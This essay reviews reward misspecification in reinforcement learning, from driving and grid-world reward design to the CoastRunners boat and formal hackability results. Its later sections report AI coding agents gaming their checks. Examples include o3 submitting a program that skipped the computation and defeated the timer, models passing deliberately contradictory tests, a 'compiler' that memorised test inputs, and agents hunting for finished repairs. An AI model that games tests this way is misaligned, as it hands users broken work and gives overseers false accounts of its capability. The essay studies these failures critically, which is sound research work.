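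Rewards for lane position are also still in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) both include a term for distance from the lane centre. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one network with such a term and an otherwise identical one with reward terms only for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) also penalises lane position, but it gives collisions more weight, with a penalty of 500 against a reward of 200 for reaching the goal, and it states its step length and termination rules. These are individual papers, so they don't give a failure rate comparable to the original 7 out of 9.

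Few tools exist for catching such flaws before training. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, some of which it describes as impractical to apply by hand. Nobody can list every bad behaviour that a reward might encourage in city traffic, but the preference test takes only a few minutes.

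A separate success measure doesn't necessarily help. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) has AI models write the reward function and judges the resulting driver by its success rate, which counts a crash and a parked car equally as failures.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to search for situations in which a reward function breaks a stated rule. One rule is that rewards for progress or comfort must never make up for a loss of safety, and CARLA's original reward function would fail this test immediately. The software can only test a reward function against the definition of "unsafe" it is given. Here the definition is based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, and someone still has to choose how close is unsafe.

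## Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers rarely get a reward function right the first time, so they train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. Authors described their process for eight driving papers, and all of them had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

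Each round of trial and error tests a reward together with one algorithm, learning rate, discount factor and length of training. If the agent does well, the designer knows only that this combination works. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative in the settings the designer tried but loses to it over a wider range of settings. The designer can also settle on a reward that misstates the task if the flaw doesn't show in the runs they watch.

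### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues studied both problems in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

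A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest choice rewards the goal directly, with 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. But the agent has to drink before it can eat, so a designer may also want to reward it for not being thirsty.

### The same reward under different settings

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, each made up of four numbers between −1 and 1. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 attempts and counted the steps the agents spent without hunger throughout training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained again, and compared the two rankings of the rewards.

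| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. At 0.07, ignoring ties, a pair of rewards has the same order under both settings only about 54% of the time.

One of the rewards gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further trials, agents with γ = 0.8 averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible 400,000, while agents with γ = 0.99 averaged about 13,000. Learning speed is a more likely cause of this gap than the objective. A steady −1 per step adds up to −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, so estimates that start near zero have to fall much further at γ = 0.99 before they are accurate. The objective is probably not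 the cause, because adding 1 to every reward would change 0.1 and −1 to 1.1 and 0 without changing which policy is best.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 rewards that practitioners had written, for 5,000 attempts each. Correlations between the algorithms' rankings of these rewards were between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward gave 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 under A2C. In a repeat with 30 trials, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the goal itself, without any extra terms.

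Some of the disagreement between rankings must be noise, since each score averages only ten agents and random variation pushes any correlation towards zero. The scores also mix learning speed with final behaviour. But the repeated trials confirm that the differences are real for at least some rewards.

The length of training can matter too. Booth and colleagues didn't vary it, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After 1,000 training attempts, agents with the simulator's standard reward scored 453, slightly less than agents whose rewards came from people or language models, which scored 462 to 485. After 1,600 attempts, agents with the standard reward scored 882. A designer who always stopped at 1,000 attempts might have replaced the standard reward when the agents only needed more training.

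### Tuning the reward and the settings together

If the best reward depends on the settings, it makes sense to search for both at once. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, first mapped this dependence in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They varied one reward weight together with one PPO setting, trying 100 values of each and running training ten times for each combination of values. The best weight on the distance to the landing site changed a lot with the settings, while the best weight on tilting hardly changed.

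Dierkes and colleagues then let an automatic search choose the reward weights, the settings or both. It scored each trained agent on a separate task measure, such as landing time or distance walked, which the agent never saw during training. These are the median scores for a simulated humanoid that has to walk as far as possible:

| What the search tuned | PPO | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 |
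| Reward weights | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Algorithm settings | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

Tuning both helped less on easier tasks, where the standard values already worked well. It also took little extra computing time. But the search finds a reward that suits one algorithm with one set of settings, and there is no reason to expect that reward to work elsewhere. Because the score comes from a separate task measure, the search can't raise it just by making the shaping rewards easier to collect.

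### What practitioners submitted

Booth and colleagues also gave the Hungry-Thirsty task to 30 people from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Participants qualified as experts if they had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and they tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the goal itself, yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

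Booth and colleagues looked for misstated tasks using value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy from the known rules of the environment. They ran it on each submission's reward and discount factor, and checked whether the resulting policy achieved as many steps without hunger as the best policy for the goal itself. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submissions passed. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 passed, so the other 16 (53%) had misstated the task.

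The test for overfitting covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward that clearly outperformed their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

The 68% figure is the weaker of the two. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, which is only four per attempt, and a participant with several discarded rewards had several chances to meet that threshold. The study also offered a $10 bonus for the best-performing agents, trained with each participant's own algorithm and settings, so participants had no reason to write a reward that would work with a different algorithm. The same is true of most real projects until someone changes the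 algorithm.

### A reward for staying at the water

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and thirst is worse than hunger. The participant's reward was 1 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both.

This ranks the four conditions sensibly, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over many steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it is hungry but never thirsty and earns 0.3 per step. If it goes to the food, it earns 1 per step while it eats. But thirst returns after ten steps on average, including the steps spent walking, and the agent then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, earning −1 per step.

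The table shows the average reward per step for both behaviours, assuming that the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty and that drinking always works. Three and nine steps are the shortest and longest distances between food and water in the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used. The second row uses another participant's reward, which is 1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only one of these, and −0.05 when it is both.

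| Reward function | Staying at the water | Eating, food 3 steps away | Eating, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Second participant | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| The goal itself | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

When the food is nine steps away, both participants' rewards make it optimal to stay at the water and never eat. The second participant could have watched an agent eat in the easy layout and not noticed this problem.

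Lowering the 0.3 to 0 would not have been enough to fix the participant's first reward. Trips to the distant food would average −0.20 per step, which is still worse than the 0 for staying put. The −1 for the walk back would have to shrink as well.

Booth and colleagues recorded what the participants said as they worked. Most (83%) ranked the conditions by how good each one is, as the first participant did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent is in each condition.

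### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this work. In the Eureka system (Ma et al., 2023), a language model reads a task description and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one and keeps the reward whose agent scores best. The language model then receives a summary of how the parts of that reward changed during training and writes new versions. In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, agents trained on the first eight rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

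Many variants followed. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic compared six of them on simulated robots, using the same language model and training algorithms. A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the others consistently beat the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

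- showing the language model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by task success
- judging each agent at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward

A small search over simple choices like these produced two new methods that ranked above all six older ones.

Revising rewards over several rounds helped less than the design of these systems suggests. Limited to 16 rewards, Eureka did about as well on most of ten robot-arm tasks when it wrote them all at once as it did over several rounds. Revision helped on three tasks that were difficult for the agents. But it didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference reward, the benchmark's own reward function, which the language model never sees. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance between the two fell significantly in 1 of 40 cases and rose in 10. This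 doesn't prove that the new rewards were wrong, because different rewards can lead to the same good behaviour, and the loop did find rewards that train agents well.

Wang and colleagues studied how such rewards fail, mostly in grid worlds where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent went in circles to collect it, as in the bicycle example, and completed the task only about 5% of the time. The table shows average success rates in three of the grid worlds.

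| Reward | Key and door | Key in a corridor | Crossing lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| Language model, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with revisions | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% |

The revisions seem to have worked very well in the first two, but the revision prompt also listed common mistakes to avoid. When Wang and colleagues removed this list and the diagnosis of what had gone wrong, leaving only the success rate and average reward, success fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. When they removed only the diagnosis, it was 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test, the language model received the same warnings and a full description of the simulator for its first attempt. Revision then had no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the language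 model about typical mistakes before it writes anything.

### High scores and strange behaviour

Agents with higher scores in the Edinburgh and Anthropic study didn't always behave better. Two raters watched clips of trained agents and judged whether each agent completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Many of the robots moved forward by flailing.

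The benchmark's own reward contributed to the problem along with the language models, because it described walking and crawling poorly. The researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reference reward as the trained agents. Any search that used this reward as a score could have the same flaw.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

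The only two raters were co-authors of the paper. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54). I wouldn't rely on these ratings to choose between two similar gaits. The main findings are more reliable, because few people would call hopping backwards normal walking, and the force on the arm was measured rather than rated.

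### Learning what you want by watching

The best defence of trial and error is that people often don't know exactly what they want until they see an agent do something else. Someone who asks for a walking robot may not think to rule out flailing until they see it happen. Planning can't produce a complete list of such requirements, so a designer who refuses to revise the reward may be stuck with a bad one.

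The study by Booth and colleagues gives some support for this, since about half of the participants named a specific error at least once before changing their reward. One realised that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty was discouraging the agent from eating, because it would have to incur that penalty on the way back to the water. The same flaw ruined the first participant's reward. Watching also helped the Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers discover that some camera angles hid the outcome and that some task descriptions were inaccurate.

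However, the participants already knew the goal, which was to maximise the steps without hunger. They were learning what their rewards did, so the study can't show how often people discover a new goal this way. The defence also justifies changing the goal when watching the agent reveals something new, but most changes in the loop are meant to make training work. If a designer raises a weight from 0.3 to 0.5, the code doesn't record whether the goal changed or the agent was just learning too slowly. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the agent learn. A designer who notices the flailing can then add a penalty for it to the problem statement, where later tuning won't remove it.

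### What an independent check needs

An independent check needs a score that doesn't include the tuned reward or the discount factor, such as steps without hunger or landing time. The search for a reward should also leave out at least one score, because it can exploit a flawed score just as an agent can exploit a flawed reward. The scratching robot did well on the reference reward but poorly on its benchmark's second score, which is based on human preferences.

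The check also has to cover situations that the designer didn't use for tuning. In Hungry Thirsty, moving the food and water further apart revealed 11 misstated rewards that had passed in the easy layouts. Retraining with a different algorithm, discount factor or training length would reveal overfitting to the settings used for tuning.

When an agent fails the check, the designer needs to know whether the objective or the learning is at fault. The designer can find out using value iteration in a small grid world, but not for a humanoid robot. For the robot, the designer can write a few bad behaviours by hand and calculate how much reward they earn, as the researchers did with the hopping program. If hopping backwards earns as much as walking, the reward is flawed regardless of what the agent learns.

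Whoever judges the behaviour needs the right information. Human ratings of task completion agreed fairly well with the benchmark scores for robot arms (0.78) but poorly for the assistive robots (0.36), partly because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. The language model that judged still frames from the videos was least accurate on the policies with the highest scores. Automatic warnings can also mislead. Wang and colleagues used a rule that flagged possible reward hacking when, early in training, an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. In a test with three runs per version, removing the rule raised success in the corridor task from 71% to 100%, apparently because the rule had prompted changes to rewards that were already working.

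Designers can set some requirements as limits instead of tuning a weight for each one. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in which the designer sets how often an event may happen, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on that event during training. With five such limits, the agent made no progress on its main task of reaching a target. After the researchers added a requirement to reach the target in 99% of attempts, the agent succeeded and kept within the limits. A limit on how often a robot may press harder than a given force means the same thing under any algorithm or discount factor, but the designer still has to think of measuring the force.

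## Scores earned without doing the task: a boat race and coding agents

The bicycle rode in circles because its designers had added a reward for riding towards the goal. OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners using only the game's own score, but the agent still went in circles. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

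The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, no boat could score as much by completing the course normally. The agent had learned the specified objective well, so the fault was in the objective itself.

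### Why a different γ doesn't help

Suppose the boat is at the entrance to the lagoon and each target is worth 1 point. On the course it would hit a target every 4 seconds and finish after 120 seconds, with 30 points. In the lagoon it would hit one every 3 seconds indefinitely.

| γ per second | Racing to the finish | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 17.1 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 30 | no limit |

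As with the robot that kept dropping the same parcel, changing γ can't fix this. Circling yields a higher return than racing at every γ above 0, because the boat hits its first, second and every later target sooner in the lagoon than on the course. Raising γ helped in the two-loop problem only because the better loop gave more total reward, whereas finishing the race gives none.

Changing the value of a target doesn't help either, since it multiplies both returns by the same amount. A bonus for finishing can help. At γ = 0.99, a bonus above about 52 points makes racing straight to the finish optimal. But the bonus adds a new measure to the objective, and how large it must be still depends on γ. Without discounting or a time limit, no bonus is large enough, because the boat can always gain more points by circling longer before it finishes.

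*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards like this one from environments with too few constraints, where the reward is reasonable but the agent finds a bug that lets it skip the challenge. Designers usually have to change the reward in the first case and the environment in the second. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

### When two reward functions can disagree

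Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxy rewards are safe to maximise. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, an agent could improve its proxy return by switching from π′ to π while doing worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

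Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms, because it gives equal scores to some outcomes the owner ranks differently but never reverses the owner's ranking.

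This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Take three simple policies and a random mixture of two of them, under the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean everything | 3 | 2 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean everything 10% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order, apart from a tie. The policy in the last row is a mixture of the first and third. The proxy ranks this mixture above cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner would rather have a clean kitchen.

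Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of policies includes some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities, a pair of reward functions is unhackable exactly when one of them gives every policy the same return or the two rank all the policies identically. Potential-based shaping meets the second condition because, for given starting states, it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

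The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. When policies can vary freely, small changes to a policy can shift these counts in many directions. Unless the two returns always rise and fall together, some shift raises one and lowers the other.

The problem remains if a designer considers only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in each state. Considering only a finite set of policies avoids it, because every true reward then has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. The theorem holds at any discount factor γ, so the only useful proxies that are safe over all policies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

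Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would wash no dishes and solve climate change, even though a dishwashing agent is unlikely to find that policy. The theorem shows that almost any proxy could mislead an agent, but not how often this will happen.

### More capable agents, lower true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how often agents scored well without doing the intended task in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained agents on each, increasing the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of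 these cases, the true reward fell suddenly as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward was based on commuting time, but the proxy reward used average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher even though the passengers in those cars never arrived. For example, if 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is 28.5, whereas if merging slows all 20 to 25, the average is 25.

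Pan and colleagues also classified the proxies by what was wrong with them, which helps to show when a change of weights could be enough:

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell with size |
|---|---|---|
| Right measures, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same thing | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, taken in only part of the area | 1 | 1 |

Proxies with the wrong measures did more damage than those with the wrong weights, but nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish a general rule. The Riverraid proxy with wrong weights counts as harmless here because network size made no difference, although training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward. The insulin case is also debatable, because the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, and many patients would prefer the proxy.

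In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even when the agents ended up exploiting the difference between them. Checking that the two rise together early in training therefore doesn't rule out exploitation later.

These were small, specialised networks, and later results on language models don't all show larger systems exploiting their rewards more.

### Coding agents that pass the tests

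In a typical training task, a coding agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a bug, and earns a reward if its code passes a set of tests. The intended goal is a correct fix, and passing the tests is only a proxy for it.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found cheating in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 on HCAST, one of its sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs, and the model cheated in every run of one task. The model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks may also have been harder, so METR couldn't say what caused the difference. METR may also have missed many cases.

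In one case, METR asked a model for a faster program. The model submitted one that skipped the computation and prevented the scorer from timing it properly, so it seemed to produce the right output almost instantly.

The CoastRunners agent had no information about races or what people wanted from them, but o3 could identify a mismatch between its plan and the user's intention. When METR asked whether its plan for the faster program matched that intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried this, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts after METR described the work as research with real-world consequences. People who did METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

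### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Cheating is hard to count when an honest solution and a shortcut can both pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests for tasks from two existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a function that should return 2 might have to return 3 to pass. They told the models in the prompt to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was flawed, so every pass counted as cheating.

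On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one expected value in them was wrong, and 54% of the time when they contradicted each other. On 103 contest-style problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These rates changed a lot with the set-up. The table gives results for tests that contradicted each other. The strict prompt told models to stop and report flawed tests, while the looser ones mainly told them not to modify the tests.

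| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt, real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt, real projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand over to a human, real projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand over to a human, real projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to hand over was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero for the models tested, but also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored this performance and still prevented one common form of cheating.

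The large effect of the strict prompt seems to conflict with METR's finding that instructions barely helped. The results may differ because METR's prompts only ruled out cheating, whereas the strict prompt and the option to hand over also gave the model something else to do. This is only a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

Some of the passes may also be honest mistakes. In ordinary work, the tests are sometimes right and the written description is out of date. Claude Opus 4.1 once followed a wrong test and gave compatibility with older code as the reason. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

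### Measurements from 2026

Cheating can also make it unclear how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different results from the same runs:

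| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement, and anything above 270 hours is far beyond the tasks it used. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

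Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the runs where it cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the same problem in larger software projects by giving agents one set of tests and withholding another. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. One produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for smaller models, the opposite of the pattern in Pan and colleagues' simulations. But some of that gap may reflect a lack of skill rather than exploitation of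 the tests, since a weak programmer can also write features that work separately but break when combined.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, advises against pooling the rates from these studies because they measure different things. For instance, GPT-5's 76% cheating rate on impossible tasks and o3's 0.7% rate on ordinary ones don't show that GPT-5 cheats a hundred times as often as o3.

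### Flawed reward or wrong lesson

A model that cheats may have learned from a reward that favoured cheating, or it may have learned the wrong lesson from a sound reward. In a well-known example of the second kind, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. Running right led to the coin during training, so it earned the same reward as seeking the coin would have. It earns nothing when the coin is somewhere else.

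The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to calculate how much reward the behaviour earned in training. The boat scored more by circling the lagoon than by racing, so the reward was misspecified. An agent that runs past a coin generalised wrongly, because collecting the coin would have scored more. Outsiders usually can't do this calculation for commercial coding agents because they don't have access to the training environments.

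They can, however, close a loophole and see whether the model still looks for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. Gui removed every later version of the code and blocked the internet, so the models could not find the finished repair. Nearly all of them searched for it anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only suspicious action came in a task about a faulty build, where Gui considered it normal engineering.

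Searching couldn't earn anything in this environment, so the reward there doesn't explain why the models searched. Gui believes they learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers. If so, both explanations are partly right, because a flawed reward taught the habit and the models carried it over to an environment where it is useless. But he didn't examine the training environments. His definition of cheating is also broad enough to include listing some system folders, which an honest programmer might do. The stronger evidence comes from models that wrote in their reasoning that they were looking for the finished repair.

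Gui found more attempts on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier ones. These results may be compatible because Gui counted searches that led nowhere, while Zhong and colleagues counted only successful cheating. To cheat successfully, the model may first need to understand the project.

*EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that the additional training contributed to the exploits, but it doesn't show whether the rewards used in that training were flawed.

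Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether the model was trying to do what its developers want or what it thinks the grader rewards. Both aims lead to the same behavior when they agree, so the researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents that made them conflict. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

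| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly followed the grader, and the gap between its two copies was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. The 87% was close to the model's rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the copy that expected a reward for honesty. These were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

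This result makes it harder to choose between the two explanations. A model that follows the grader earns full reward even when the grader is perfect, so training does not penalise it for doing so. Correcting the reward function late in training might therefore improve the model's behaviour only where it predicts that grader will be used.

### Repairing the measure and the habit

Changing γ helps no more with a coding agent than it did with the boat. Suppose a genuine repair takes 20,000 tokens and passes the tests 60% of the time, while a shortcut takes 5,000 tokens and always passes. Without discounting, the returns are 0.6 and 1. At γ = 0.9999 they are 0.08 and 0.61, so discounting increases the shortcut's relative advantage, just as it favours short answers in reasoning models. If the shortcut fails the tests, its return is 0 at every γ.

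A penalty for detected cheating can help, but how much depends on how reliably cheating is detected. The Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as checkers caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on real projects. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, detected cheating earns −1 and an honest failure earns 0. At a detection rate of 42%, cheating on an otherwise unsolvable task earns 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 on average, which is still better than failing honestly. Doubling the penalty lowers this average to −0.26. But a kind of cheating that the checker never detects earns 1 however large the penalty is, so a larger penalty gives the agent more reason to find one.

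METR warned about this in 2025, citing OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in ways that were harder to detect. Instead of punishing the model, METR suggested using the detector to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring code, though someone has to notice each loophole first.

It may not undo what the model has already learned. In a 2025 Anthropic study of production training, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues linked reward hacking in coding tasks to much broader problems, including deception and sabotage under some conditions. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as an aim separate from doing the task. In their test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its rewards shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

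One mitigation, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions during training but not the reward. The prompt requests or allows the unwanted behaviour, so a model that exploits a loophole is not disobeying its instructions. The aim is to keep the model from learning disobedience as a general habit, so that it behaves properly when the normal instructions return. A separate study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that developers may struggle to predict which prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Højmark and colleagues add that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

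## Stating the intended objective separately from the training signal

In most of the cases so far, one formula both defined success and produced the signal the agent learned from. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, and this approach can be extended to the other settings. Before training starts, the designer writes down a fixed objective for judging outcomes. The designer then tunes the discount factor, shaping rewards and temperature, and keeps whichever values produce the agent that scores best on that objective.

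For a warehouse robot, the written objective could be the number of different parcels it delivers undamaged in an eight-hour shift, minus 50 for each collision with a person, averaged over ten floor plans not used for training. An engineer can train one robot with γ = 0.99 and a bonus for approaching the station, and another with γ = 0.999 and no bonus, then compare them on this score. OpenAI used win rate in this way for Dota 2. If late parcels cost the warehouse money, the written objective should include a deadline or a discount, and nobody should change it to stabilize training.

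Someone still has to choose the 50, but the warehouse's owner can see that number and question it, which is rarely possible with a weight inside a training script.

### Outcomes instead of methods

Two standard textbooks give similar advice on stating an objective. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig recommend basing the performance measure on what one wants in the environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave. Their example is a vacuum cleaner that scores points for the dirt it picks up, and can therefore raise its score by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* recommends rewarding a chess program for winning rather than for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to do so even when it loses the game.

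The intended objective is easy to state in chess. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. Go also requires choosing a rule set, because its rule sets differ in rare cases. According to *The Reward Problem* (2024), AlphaGo's training used a rule set that gives every possible game a computable score.

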